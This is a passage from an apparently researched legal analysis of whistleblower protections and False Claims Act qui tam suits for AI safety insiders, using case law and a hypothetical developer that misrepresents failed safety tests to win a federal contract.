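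The administration has also relied directly on the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution to dismiss some officials. In June 2026 the full Federal Circuit agreed to hear a challenge to such dismissals (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). A ruling for the administration might apply only to employees with significant legal authority, which would probably exclude most evaluators. A broader ruling could leave the Board unable to reverse a president's dismissal of a whistleblower.

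Inspectors general are not fully insulated from the president either, since Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025. If the evaluator's evidence implicates the White House, a congressional committee is the recipient the president has the least control over. The Act protects her report to Congress, but if her managers fire her for it, she will normally still have to ask the Special Counsel and the Board for her job back.

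## Suing on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act

The False Claims Act lets an engineer sue on the government's behalf over conduct that defrauded the federal government, even if she is not an employee. This is called a qui tam suit, and the person who brings it is called a relator. The suit addresses the fraud itself, whereas a successful retaliation claim can get an engineer her job back but does not address the conduct she reported.

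### How a qui tam suit runs

The relator files her complaint in a federal court under seal, so at first only the court and the government can see it. She also gives the Justice Department a written account of substantially all her important evidence. The department has at least 60 days to investigate, and judges often grant extensions, which can keep a case secret for years.

The department then decides whether to intervene. If it does, it takes main responsibility for the case, and the relator receives 15% to 25% of any money recovered. If it declines, she can continue on her own and receive 25% to 30%. A losing defendant must also pay her reasonable legal costs. A court can reduce the share of a relator who planned and initiated the fraud, and a relator convicted of a crime for her part in it gets nothing.

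The seal gives investigators time to gather evidence before the company knows about the suit, but it makes a qui tam suit a poor way to warn the public. If an engineer files in January about a model that goes on sale in March, the case may still be sealed in December. The government can act on her evidence in the meantime, but the Act does not require it to stop the sale.

The government can also end a relator's case against her wishes, as happened to Brook Jackson. Ventavia, which ran three test sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial, hired her as a regional director in September 2020. She told her supervisors about departures from the trial's rules and recommended a pause in enrolment. About two weeks into the job, she contacted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Ventavia fired her the same day. She sued, and the government at first declined to intervene. It later intervened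 to have the fraud claims dismissed, arguing that they lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would burden its agencies. The appeals court upheld the dismissal on 13 November in *United States of America ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (Judge Willett, 2026).

In *Polansky* (2023), the Supreme Court held that if the government asks to dismiss a whistleblower's suit under the Act, the judge must agree in "all but the most exceptional cases". An administration that had publicly praised an AI model, or depended on it for military work, could therefore end a suit over claims about the model's safety even if the whistleblower had good evidence.

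### Why a relator needs no injury of her own

A plaintiff in federal court must normally have suffered an injury. If a developer cheats an agency out of $10 million, the engineer who discovers the fraud has not been injured, because the money was the agency's. The prospect of a reward does not count as an injury. If it did, anyone could gain the right to sue by betting on the outcome of a case.

In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a relator, the private person who sues on the government's behalf, can sue over the government's loss. Jonathan Stevens, a former lawyer for the Vermont agency, alleged that it had overstated its employees' hours to get more federal grant money. The Court reasoned that the False Claims Act partially assigns the government's damages claim to the relator, who can then sue just as someone who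 buys a debt can sue the debtor without having lent the money. The Court also relied on the long history of such suits in England and early America. Stevens still lost, because the Court held that relators cannot use the Act to sue a state agency.

The assignment theory explains damages better than it explains penalties, because a claim for lost money resembles property that its owner can transfer, while a penalty punishes a breach of public law. That difference matters to the constitutional challenge to qui tam suits, which *Stevens* left open.

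### What the relator has to prove

A typical False Claims Act case has four elements:

- **A claim:** the defendant requested federal money or caused someone else to request it.
- **Falsity:** the claim was false or fraudulent, or depended on a false record or statement.
- **Knowledge:** the defendant knew of the falsity, deliberately avoided learning of it, or recklessly disregarded it.
- **Materiality:** the falsehood could naturally influence the government's decision to pay.

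A developer can be liable even if it never bills the government directly. If a cloud company sells the developer's model to an agency, and the developer's lies cause the cloud company to submit a false bill, the developer may have caused a false claim.

*Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016) deals with falsity and materiality. A teenager died of a seizure after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic where many staff lacked the required licences or supervision. The clinic had billed Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, using codes for particular services and types of staff. The Supreme Court held that a bill can be false because of what it leaves out, at least if it makes specific claims about a service and the omission makes them misleading half-truths.

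The Court also held that the test for materiality is demanding. A requirement is not material merely because the government could refuse to pay when a contractor breaks it. If the government pays in full even though it actually knows about the breach, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material.

In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a defendant's knowledge depends on what it actually believed when it submitted the claims. The defendant pharmacies had reported their higher retail prices to government health programmes as their "usual and customary" prices, although many customers paid less. The Court rejected their argument that they could not be liable if their reading of that phrase was objectively reasonable, even if they had not believed it at the time.

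### The $10 million sale

In the five-insider case, the developer's public statement that its safeguards passed the cyberattack test is probably false, because they failed in 30 of 100 runs. But the engineer has to connect that statement to the sale, because a statement to the public is not a request for federal money.

The simplest connection would be a sales proposal that repeated the statement. Courts can treat every bill under a contract as false if the seller won the contract by lying. An invoice could also be a half-truth under *Escobar* if it contains a specific claim about the product. Billing for "a model with tested cyberattack safeguards" makes such a claim, but billing for "an annual software licence" may not.

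It is harder to say whether payment depended on the test result. If the agency had listed a pass among its conditions for buying the model, the result was very likely material. If it bought the model to summarise internal reports and never asked about cyberattacks, the developer could argue that the agency would have paid regardless of the result. The agency's reaction to the truth would be important evidence. If it learned of the 30 failures, confirmed them and renewed the licence at full price, the engineer's case would be much weaker, although she could point to other reasons for the renewal, such as the lack of a replacement.

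After *SuperValu*, the developer's possible defence that fewer than 40 failures counted as a pass depends on when it adopted that standard and whether it believed in it. An email from before the test that set the limit at 40 would be good evidence of honesty, but a limit that its lawyers worked out after the suit began would not help.

The engineer and the contractor both knew the result, but they may have had no part in the sale. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a federal appeals court in Washington held that a jury could not find a company liable for knowing fraud by combining innocent facts known to different employees. A relator in that court would need evidence that someone responsible for the sale knew about the failures or recklessly avoided finding out. An email from a sales director asking the safety team not to send the results until the contract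 was signed would be strong evidence.

Fraud complaints must also give specific details, which is difficult for an engineer who has never seen the contract or an invoice. A salesperson may know what the company promised but not what happened in the test. The engineer and the salesperson would have a stronger case if they filed together.

### What the suit could be worth

A defendant must pay three times the government's damages plus a penalty for each false claim. If the agency paid $10 million and the model was worth nothing to it, the damages are $10 million, which triples to $30 million. But if the model was useful for other work and worth $6 million even with its weak safeguards, the damages may be only $4 million, which triples to $12 million. In *Science Applications*, the court held that jurors should not assume a company's services had no value just because it had hidden conflicts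 of interest.

| | Relator's share | Triple damages of $30 million | Triple damages of $12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government intervenes | 15–25% | $4.5–7.5 million | $1.8–3 million |
| Government declines | 25–30% | $7.5–9 million | $3–3.6 million |

The Justice Department's 2025 inflation adjustment set the penalty at $14,308 to $28,619 per claim. If the developer had sent 12 false monthly invoices, penalties would add about $172,000 to $343,000, and the relator would receive the same percentage of that sum.

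Penalties matter more when a contract's price is very low. If a developer lied to win a contract like OpenAI's $1 deal with federal agencies, an agency's triple damages would be $3, but one false invoice could bring a penalty of $28,619. Even a 30% share of the total would earn the whistleblower less than $8,600, which few people would consider worth years of litigation.

Most successful cases settle for less than the maximum, so the figures in the table are closer to a ceiling than a forecast.

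### Cases and contracts involving AI

No public False Claims Act case appears to concern a false claim about an AI model's safety, though such cases may exist under seal. The closest precedents involve cybersecurity, where buyers also cannot easily check technical safeguards.

In November 2026 the defence contractor ILC agreed to pay $13 million to settle allegations that it had not met security requirements in its federal contracts. According to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026), the relator was ILC's former director of security, who alleged that he had raised the problems internally without result. Consultants had told the company that it was missing dozens of required controls. The relator will receive $2.35 million, about 18% of the settlement. ILC did not admit liability, and its parent company said it had resolved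 the issues before settling (Starks, *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*, 2026).

The ILC relator also sued Gray Analytics, an accredited security assessor that had worked for the company. The Justice Department did not join that claim, and the relator later dropped it, so it establishes nothing about the assessor's conduct. But the suit shows that an outside evaluator can become a defendant. If a testing firm knowingly signed a false report and a developer used it to sell a model to an agency, a relator could argue that the firm helped cause the false claims.

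Illumina's 2025 settlement is closer to a case that an AI developer might face. The company, which makes gene-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million over allegations that it had sold agencies systems with insecure software while claiming to follow cybersecurity standards. A former manager brought the case. The Justice Department argued that the claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into the machines. By the same reasoning, a developer could defraud an agency by lying about a model's safeguards even if no attacker got past them.

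The ILC case depended on detailed contract terms. Crowell & Moring's *Two New FCA Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight The Importance Of Mastering The Basics* (2026) lists defence purchasing clauses that required ILC to apply named security controls and keep a record of its own scores. A relator could compare ILC's conduct with those clauses. No similar federal purchasing terms appear to exist for tests of dangerous AI capabilities.

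Existing AI purchasing terms mostly cover other subjects. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only large language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and in a December memo the White House budget office told them to put those requirements into contracts. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a draft clause from the General Services Administration that would require "American AI Systems", neutral and nonpartisan outputs, and government ownership of data. An industry group said the requirement for American AI was ill-defined and probably infeasible.

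Companies could falsely certify that they meet terms like these, but some false certifications would be easier to prove in court than others. A company that promised an American model and secretly used a foreign one would have told a fairly clear lie. A promise of neutral outputs is harder to prove false, because people disagree about what neutrality requires. An agency that wants to rely on a safety test could avoid this problem by specifying the test, the model version and the highest acceptable failure rate in the contract. Those details would also make an engineer's evidence of a failed test much more useful.

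Such terms could attract relators because, as National Law Review's *The Expanding False Claims Act* explains, the Justice Department increasingly examines what contractors certify as well as what they bill.

### Dangers without government money

The Act's main weakness as a tool for AI safety is that it protects federal money and property, not the public. Suppose a developer sells a chatbot only to consumers, and an engineer can prove that it gives workable instructions for making a nerve agent. She could not sue under the Act, even if the company had lied to every customer, because nobody has made a false claim for federal money. An employee could sue, however, if a company overcharged an agency for a harmless transcription tool.

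A federal contract alone is not enough for a False Claims Act case. If the developer sells the dangerous chatbot to an agency and describes it accurately, it has not lied to get the money. If it lies to the Commerce Department's AI testing unit about a model it supplies free for testing, it may commit the crime of making a false statement to the government, but the lie is not a claim for payment. The lie could support a False Claims Act case if another agency later relied on the unit's results when buying the model.

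An insider with evidence of a danger but not of fraud has to rely on other laws, such as section 4712, the procurement statute. The False Claims Act also offers financial rewards for only some kinds of safety evidence, so a rational employee might spend more effort documenting a misleading invoice than a more serious flaw in a consumer product.

### Other relators and public information

While a qui tam case is pending, only the government may bring a related action based on the same underlying facts. If the contractor files on Monday and the engineer files essentially the same case on Tuesday, a court will normally dismiss hers. Because his complaint is sealed, she may not learn of it for years. She would have avoided this by filing jointly with him.

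The rule prevents duplicate cases that would help only the people bringing them, but it can favour an insider who files quickly over one who investigates carefully. Judges disagree about how similar two cases must be for the rule to apply. In March 2026 a divided federal appeals court revived a suit against Lockheed Martin that a trial judge had dismissed under the rule, and its three judges wrote three opinions, as Sidley's *Fifth Circuit Panel Produces Three Opinions* (2026) reports. The rule blocks later suits only while the first is pending. If the contractor's suit failed on a technicality, the engineer could file a new one, provided she still met the Act's time limits.

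The public disclosure bar prevents people from copying a fraud allegation from the news and claiming a reward for it. A court must dismiss a qui tam suit, unless the government objects, if substantially the same allegations or transactions have already appeared in:

- the news media;
- a federal report, hearing, audit or investigation;
- a federal court or administrative hearing in which the government or its agent was a party.

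Many courts use a formula from *Springfield Terminal* (1994) to decide whether a fraud is already public. Under the formula, the false version of the facts (X) and the true version (Y) together reveal the fraud (Z). In the five-insider case, the developer's statement (X) is public but the test records (Y) are not, so the engineer can file without difficulty. If a newspaper prints the 30 failures next to the company's statement, both X and Y will be public, and the fraud will therefore be public too.

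She could still sue if she were an original source. She can qualify by voluntarily giving the government her information before it becomes public, or by having knowledge that is independent of the public information and materially adds to it, and giving that knowledge to the government before suing. Suppose the newspaper reported only the failure rate, and she has an email in which the sales director asked staff to hide that rate from the agency. The email would probably add something material because it shows who knew, but a second copy of the published test table probably would not.

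An engineer considering both a suit and an interview should therefore go to the government first. If she talks to a reporter before she files, the resulting article could bar her suit unless she proves that she was an original source.

### Protection from retaliation

Section 3730(h) of the False Claims Act protects employees, contractors and agents from retaliation for lawful steps to further a case under the Act or to stop violations of it. They are protected even if they have not filed a qui tam suit, and a report to a manager can be enough. An employee who wins can get her job back, double back pay, interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. She has three years to sue and can go straight to federal court.

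The contractor in the five-insider case probably has no retaliation claim under California's Labor Code, but he could sue under section 3730(h) if the developer ended his contract because he objected to its billing an agency for a misdescribed model.

The Act's protection against retaliation covers only reports about defrauding the government. According to Willett's opinion, an employee must show that she engaged in protected activity, that her employer knew about it, and that it caused the retaliation. Jackson lost her retaliation claim as well as her fraud claims. The trial judge found that she had not sufficiently alleged either protected activity or her employer's knowledge of it, and the appeals court agreed. The short interval between her call to the FDA and her dismissal was not enough to sustain the claim.

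In another case, a medical device company's former employee lost his retaliation claim because he had not alleged that he believed the company submitted, or would submit, fraudulent claims for government payment, according to Mealey's *3rd Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of FCA Retaliation Claim Against Device Maker* (2026). Safety staff could easily make the same mistake. An engineer who writes "these safeguards fail too often, and we should delay the release" has warned of a danger but has not clearly objected to a fraud. She would clearly object to one if she wrote "we told the agency that this model passed, and we are billing it for a model that failed".

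Several federal appeals courts also require the employee to prove that she would not have suffered the retaliation if she had kept quiet, which is harder than meeting the contributing-factor test in section 4712. An engineer whose report covers both fraud and danger may therefore want to use both statutes.

### The constitutional challenge

The most serious threat to qui tam suits comes from Article II of the Constitution. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, sued her employer and related companies in 2019, alleging that they had submitted false diagnosis codes to get more money from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. In September 2024 Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle in Florida dismissed the case because she considered the qui tam provisions unconstitutional. Her argument had four premises:

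1. The Constitution requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint officers of the United States.
2. Anyone who exercises significant federal authority and occupies a continuing position established by law is such an officer.
3. A relator exercises significant authority, because she decides whom to sue in the government's name and what penalties to seek.
4. The position of relator is continuing, because the law defines its powers and it exists whether or not anyone fills it.

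Since nobody appoints relators, Mizelle concluded that the arrangement breaches the Constitution's Appointments Clause.

The first two premises come from the Constitution and Supreme Court precedent. Zafirov and the Justice Department, which defended the Act, disputed the third, arguing that a relator is a private party pursuing a private interest. The outcome of the case depended on the fourth premise.

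On 1 September 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, reversed the decision. Judge Branch (2026), in *United States of America v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC*, explained that a relator is not an officer of the United States because her role lasts for one case, brings at most a single payment, and ends if she abandons the suit. She compared relators to a nineteenth-century merchant whom customs officials chose to value particular goods, and who was also not an officer.

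The companies pointed out that independent counsels, who investigated senior officials, were officers even though each had only one task. Branch replied that independent counsels were on the public payroll and that a new one could take over a predecessor's unfinished investigation. If a relator dies, her estate can continue the case, but no new relator takes her place.

This convincingly answers the fourth premise, because an "office" that begins when someone files a complaint and ends with the case looks more like the position of an ordinary plaintiff. But the ruling is narrow, because the court did not decide whether relators exercise significant authority, and it sent two other arguments back to the trial judge.

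One constitutional objection to these suits relies on the Vesting Clause, which gives executive power to the president. Opponents argue that suing to punish a breach of public law is an executive power, so a private person cannot exercise it even if she is not an officer. The assignment theory from *Stevens* partly answers this, because the relator is enforcing her own interest to the extent that she owns a share of the government's damages claim. This answer is weaker for penalties. Supporters also cite the early Congresses, which passed qui tam laws soon after the Constitution took effect, though an old practice does not prove that every modern version is valid.

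Opponents' other argument is that the president cannot fulfill his duty to take care that the laws are faithfully executed if private people run cases without enough supervision. The government's power to take over or dismiss a suit is a good answer, and its success in ending Jackson's case shows that it can use this power in practice.

The Supreme Court does not appear to have acted in Zafirov's case since the ruling. On 18 May 2026, more than three months before the ruling, it refused to hear Eli Lilly's challenge to a judgment of about $220 million, according to Baker Donelson's *Biding Time*. That refusal did not decide the constitutional question. Holland & Knight's *Tick Tock* notes that Justices Clarence Thomas, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett have all suggested that the Court should consider it. But National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo* says the Court may be less likely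 to take Zafirov's case because the appeals courts agree and part of the dispute has gone back to the trial judge.

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey and Pennsylvania, could create a disagreement. As of October 2026, it was still considering a $1.64 billion judgment that a relator won against the drug company Janssen without the government's intervention. At the hearing, one judge asked why opponents were attacking the whole qui tam system rather than only its use in cases the government had declined to join, according to Mondaq's *The Third Circuit Joins The FCA Constitutionality Debate*.

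If the courts barred whistleblowers only from continuing alone after the Justice Department declines a case, the engineer could still file and collect a share if the department intervened. If the courts struck down all private suits on the government's behalf, she could still give her evidence to the department, which could bring the case itself, but she would lose her statutory right to a share. Her protection from retaliation would probably survive either ruling, because she can sue over her own lost job without acting for the government.

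## Government auditors and evaluators as relators

Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question allow a federal employee to bring a qui tam suit over a fraud she discovered while doing her job, although the Justice Department has opposed such suits for decades. But once the fraud becomes public, an employee whose job is to find fraud will usually lose the right to sue.

The False Claims Act lets "a person" sue, so a court may have to decide whether that includes a public employee. It must also decide whether the allegations were already public. If they were, the employee can sue only if she is an original source, which requires her to have given her information to the government "voluntarily". Until 2010, she also needed "direct and independent knowledge" of that information.

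Before 1986 the False Claims Act barred suits based on information the government already had, which in practice excluded government employees. Congress removed that bar in 1986 without saying whether those employees could now sue.

### From LeBlanc to Fine

In *LeBlanc v. Raytheon* (1990), the relator was a quality assurance specialist who worked for the government on defence contracts. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to exclude all government employees from being relators but ruled against him. As Judge Hall (1995) summarises in *United States ex rel. Fine v. Chevron, U.S.A., Inc*, the court reasoned that uncovering fraud was a condition of LeBlanc's job, so the "fruits" of his work belonged to the government and his knowledge was not independent.

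The Eleventh Circuit was more generous in *Williams v. NEC* (1991). Arthur Williams, an Air Force lawyer, had learned through his job of alleged bid-rigging on telecommunications contracts. Nobody had made the scheme public before he sued, so the court held that he did not have to be an original source. It also refused to add an exclusion for public employees that Congress had not written. The government feared that employees would race to file before it had finished investigating. The court answered that the complaint stays under seal at first and that the government can take over the case or dismiss it (quoted in Bucy 2007, *Whether Government Employees Should Qualify As Relators*).

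Harold Fine helped manage a regional audit office for the Energy Department's inspector general, where he supervised audits and edited reports. He left in 1992, apparently frustrated that his superiors did not act on every violation he raised, and filed seven qui tam suits within a year. In two of them, whose defendants included Chevron and the University of California, he conceded that the allegations were already public, because inspectors general must publish summaries of their work. In *Fine v. Chevron* (1995), the Ninth Circuit held that he was not an original source because the government had paid him a salary to disclose fraud, so his disclosures were not voluntary.

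The judges disagreed about what "voluntarily" means. Judge Leavy, dissenting, pointed out that he chose to obey his legal duty not to jaywalk. In his view, Congress had used the word only to exclude people who gave information under subpoena. Judge Kozinski replied that on this view a man who hands his money to an armed robber might be acting voluntarily, and courts would have to guess what each relator had been thinking. Leavy was right that people can choose to do their duty, but the majority's test is easier to apply because a court can check the relator's job description.

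It is less clear how specific the duty must be. All federal employees must disclose fraud under the government's ethics rules, and Hall left open whether that general duty is enough to make a report involuntary. The Ninth Circuit later accepted an Army Corps of Engineers lawyer as an original source, although he had a professional duty to tell his superiors what he thought the law required. Judge Kleinfeld, dissenting in the later case *United States ex rel. Biddle v. Board of Trustees*, could see no proper way to distinguish that lawyer from a relator whom the court had rejected.

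Another of Fine's suits, *United States ex rel. Fine v. MK-Ferguson Co* (1996), concerned radioactive waste at a uranium site in Oregon. The trial judge dismissed the case after finding that the allegations were public and that Fine was not an original source. Other people had conducted the audits, so his knowledge was not direct. The Tenth Circuit, which covers Colorado and several neighbouring states, upheld the dismissal without deciding when a federal employee can be a relator.

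In a companion case that vLex reproduces, Fine had shown outsiders his correspondence about an audit before he resigned and sued. The Tenth Circuit held that telling even one person with no connection to the alleged fraud could make the allegation public. A public employee who shows her evidence to a friend for advice could therefore damage her case.

### The postmaster and the oil auditors

Mary Holmes was the postmaster of Poncha Springs, Colorado. The Tenth Circuit's *United States ex rel. Holmes v. Consumer Insurance Group* (2003) describes how she discovered that an insurance company was sending bulk mail from another post office at a rate meant for items heavier than about 3.3 ounces, though each item weighed 0.3 ounces. She and a colleague put the loss at about $200,000 a year. Postal rules required her to report this kind of fraud, and after she did, her employer gave her a $500 bonus.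 She sued about a year after postal inspectors had begun to investigate, and the government asked the court to remove her from the case.

The court let her remain in the case as a relator. It held that "a person" includes every human being, and that investigators had not made the fraud public by questioning three people who already knew about it. Because the fraud had not been made public, she did not have to show that she had reported it voluntarily.

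Three judges dissented. Chief Judge Tacha argued that Holmes had found the fraud as the government's representative, so she could not sue "for the person and for the United States Government" as if she and the government were separate. The majority answered that Holmes was acting for the government when she found the fraud and for herself when she sued. This is the better reading of the Act, which has no exception for people with a duty to report. But Tacha had good reason to question whether the suit was useful, because Holmes acknowledged in her brief that she sued only after she was confident that the government was investigating adequately.

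Bobby Maxwell's case is a better argument for letting public employees sue. He was a senior auditor at the Minerals Management Service, the Interior Department agency that collected oil royalties, and was investigating the oil company Kerr-McGee. A jury found for him and awarded $7.5 million, according to the opinion on FindLaw, but the trial judge held that the information behind his suit was already public. The Tenth Circuit reversed in 2008 because the information had been disclosed only to a state auditor who had a duty to keep it confidential.

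In *United States ex rel. Maxwell v. Kerr-McGee Oil & Gas Corporation*, Judge Blackburn later denied the company's renewed attempt to overturn the verdict. Westword's *Drilled, Baby, Drilled* reports that Maxwell's superiors had blocked his investigation and that the case eventually settled for $26 million.

Randall Little and Joel Arnold audited royalties for the same agency. They alleged that Shell had cheated the government of at least $19 million by deducting the cost of gathering and storing oil on 12 offshore platforms. They told their superior, but as far as they knew, no agency acted. In *Little v. Shell Exploration & Production Company*, Judge Southwick (2012) held that they could sue even though their job was to find fraud. He also held that they could not be original sources, because their job required them to report what they found. Their suit could therefore survive only if the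 alleged fraud had not been public.

In *United States ex rel. Little v. Shell Exploration & Production Company*, the trial judge twice found that the alleged fraud had already been publicly disclosed, partly because Shell had openly asked the agency to change its rules on deductions. On appeal, Judge Davis (2015) rejected this reasoning because a company that asks to change a rule has not announced that it will break it. He also held that an audit the agency had kept private was not a public disclosure. The appeals court revived the case and sent it to a different judge.

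### What changed in 2010

Congress rewrote the public disclosure bar in March 2010, but Southwick applied the old text because Little and Arnold had sued in 2006.

Under the new text, an employee can be an original source if she voluntarily reports before publication, or if she later reports independent knowledge that materially adds to what is public. Reports, audits and investigations now count as public disclosures only if they are federal. The government can also now object to a dismissal, but it has little reason to do this for its own employees, whose suits it usually opposes.

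| Older holding | Position since 2010 |
|---|---|
| A public employee is a "person" (*Williams*, *Holmes*, *Little*) | Survives, because Congress did not change this provision |
| Information is not public if it stays inside the government or goes to someone bound to keep it confidential (*Maxwell*, *Little*) | Probably survives |
| An auditor whose job is to disclose fraud does not do so voluntarily (*Fine v. Chevron*, *Little*) | Probably survives, because both ways of being an original source require a voluntary report |
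| An auditor's knowledge is not independent because it belongs to the government (*LeBlanc*) | Irrelevant to someone who voluntarily reported before publication, but could still affect someone who did not |
| An auditor who relies on colleagues' audits lacks direct knowledge (*MK-Ferguson*) | No longer applies in this form, because Congress removed "direct" |

The amendment therefore helps employees who learn of a fraud indirectly and have no particular duty to report it, but it does much less for auditors like Fine.

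### Private profit from public work

In *Fine v. Chevron*, the government warned that auditors who stood to gain financially would spend working hours looking for profitable cases and hide evidence from their superiors until they could sue. It also argued that companies would stop cooperating with audits, and that defence lawyers would use the auditors' financial stake to discredit them as witnesses.

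The worry about distorted work is serious for AI. Suppose an evaluator has time to test either a fairly safe model that its developer sold to an agency or a more dangerous model that only consumers use, but not both. If the developer of the safer model had lied about it and owed $12 million in triple damages, even a 15% share would bring the evaluator $1.8 million. She could earn no such reward from testing the other model, however alarming the result.

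Losing cooperation could also hurt the Commerce Department's AI testing unit more than it hurt the royalty auditors. Oil companies had to account for what they owed under their leases, but developers give the unit their unreleased models voluntarily. A developer might share fewer models if it thought any tester could use the results to sue.

The best opposing argument is that agencies sometimes ignore their own auditors. Southwick observed that bureaucracies can be slow, short of money, or subject to corruption and "restrictive partisan agendas", and that the possibility of a suit may prompt them to act. *Oil & Gas Auditor in NYT*, a post by the watchdog group POGO, notes that Maxwell was one of several Interior Department auditors who sued oil companies. If several auditors in one department believe they have to sue to recover its money, the problem may lie with their managers as well as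 with the Act's incentives.

The government can also dismiss a suit that would do more harm than good. At the hearing in *Little*, it admitted that this power was enough to deal with its ethical concerns, but said it did not want to face the political consequences of dismissing suits that might have merit. That reluctance is a poor reason for courts to ban the suits. The dismissal power does not resolve the concern about distorted work, though, because the hope of a reward can influence an evaluator long before anyone files a complaint.

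### Ethics rules and the reward

Federal ethics rules prohibit employees from improperly using non-public information to further their private interests, and from using public office for private gain or government time and property for personal purposes. An evaluator who drafts her complaint on an office computer during a test run would clearly break these rules. It is harder to say whether a suit that the Act permits is an *improper* use of what she learned at work.

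The criminal conflict-of-interest law, 18 U.S.C. 208, is a more serious risk. It prohibits federal employees from taking part in their official role in matters where they have a financial interest. Judge Garza, who agreed with the result in *Little*, warned that on a plain reading the auditors could be criminally liable for suing. His reading seems too broad, because an employee who sues for herself is not acting in her official role. But if she kept testing the developer's model after deciding to sue, she would be working on a matter in which she had a financial stake. She would be wise to withdraw from that work, though she may find it hard to explain why without revealing a sealed complaint.

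She could also win the case but have to give up her share of the recovery. In *Little*, the government argued that an employee who breaks the ethics rules would hold her share for the government. Neither Southwick nor the Tenth Circuit decided whether this is right. Justice Department guidelines from 1996 treat a relator's having learned of the fraud in a government job as a reason to recommend a smaller share, which implies that she should still get something.

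### Proposals to limit these suits

In 1992, Congress considered two bills on suits based on information that employees gained in their government jobs. H.R. 4563 would have limited these suits, and S. 2785 would have banned them. Neither became law. But Congress did exclude public employees from a similar reward scheme for reporting bank fraud, as Bucy points out. That law rules out information that current or former federal and state employees gathered on the job, which shows that Congress can write such an exclusion.

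A ban would have stopped both Holmes, whose case the government was pursuing, and Maxwell, whose superiors had blocked his. A better rule would let a public employee sue only if she had reported the fraud in writing and the government had taken no serious action within, say, a year. Leavy suggested a similar rule in *Fine*, writing that an auditor must first give the government a chance to act on the allegations. The waiting period would remove most of the reward for hiding evidence, because the year would not begin until the employee handed it over. She could still choose what to test with a reward in mind, so Congress might also want to reduce her share.

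### The evaluator at the Commerce Department

In the five-insider case, suppose the developer told the purchasing agency that its model had passed the test, although its records show 30 failures in 100 runs. The evaluator at the Commerce Department's testing unit discovers this. If the unit has not published the finding and no newspaper has reported it, she can probably sue. Whether she reported the fraud voluntarily does not matter at this stage. She would still have to prove that the false assurance was material to the $10 million sale.

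The unit can share the result with the purchasing agency without making it public. Briefing the developer is riskier. Under *Holmes*, telling people who already know about the fraud does not make it public, but the Second Circuit, which covers New York, held in 1992 that telling a company's innocent employees does. If the unit's staff explained the contradiction to 40 of the developer's engineers, most of whom had never heard of it, a court in New York could treat the fraud as public.

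If the unit publishes the 30 failures, anyone can compare them with the developer's public statement. A court would then probably dismiss her suit unless she was an original source. She could argue she told the government before publication, but the developer would reply that she was only handing in work her employer had paid for. If she sued in California, *Fine v. Chevron* would probably apply, and under its reasoning her test report looks involuntary.

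She could argue that her job is to measure models, not to disclose fraud. The argument is stronger for anything she learned outside her assigned work. Suppose a colleague at the purchasing agency mentions over lunch that the developer had promised in writing that the model passed, and she takes this to the inspector general. Only the general duty to disclose fraud required her to do that. If a court held that this duty alone made her report involuntary, almost no federal employee could be an original source for a fraud they reported. Congress probably did not intend this, since it excluded only a few specific kinds of suit by government personnel.

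If the evaluator's superiors read her report and do nothing, she gains no additional right to sue. She keeps the right she already has if they also keep the finding secret, but prompt publication may prevent her from suing. This makes some sense, because the suit is most useful when the agency has failed to act. But it also gives an evaluator who controls the publication date a reason to delay, so she should leave that decision to someone else.

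Her managers would not control a suit, but the administration could still try to end it by having the Justice Department ask the judge to dismiss it. If officials had suppressed the finding to protect the developer, they might also want the suit dismissed.

The evaluator at UK AISI might find it easier to qualify as an original source. The Act does not limit relators to Americans, and she has no duty to report fraud to the US government, so a report to the Justice Department would look voluntary. UK AISI's published test reports would not be federal reports, though press coverage of them could still make the fraud public. Her main difficulty would be that British law on official information might prevent her from handing over the evidence.

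## Rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom

EU law protects more kinds of people than most American whistleblower laws, but mainly when they report breaches of EU law. British law protects fewer kinds of people but also covers reports of danger. In both systems, officials have much less freedom than company staff to take evidence to outsiders.

### The EU whistleblower directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) sets minimum standards that each member state must put into its own law. It covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, directors, trainees, job applicants, former staff, and people who work for a contractor or supplier. It also protects colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation, and any company that the whistleblower owns or works for.

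The Directive's protection for companies could help outside evaluators. In the United States, a developer can usually drop a testing firm after one of the firm's staff reports the developer. The Directive forbids cancelling a service contract or causing a loss of business in retaliation for a report, so the firm itself could seek compensation. The developer would need a good reason for dropping the firm, such as late or careless work.

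A whistleblower must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that it concerns a breach the Directive covers. Companies with at least 50 workers must run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge each report within seven days, and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. She can skip this channel and report directly to a national authority, which must also acknowledge the report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases.

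The Directive also protects a whistleblower who goes public if:

- she has reported to an authority, directly or after reporting internally, and nobody took appropriate action in time;
- she reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage;
- she reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or achieve little, for example because the authority is colluding with the company.

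Suppose an engineer discovers on Friday that a model due for release on Monday has no working safeguards against attacks on hospitals. She could rely on the danger condition and go to a newspaper at once, as long as she reasonably believed that the release would breach EU law. But artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the EU's AI Act, warns that national versions of the rules differ and often include restrictions that make going to the press a last resort.

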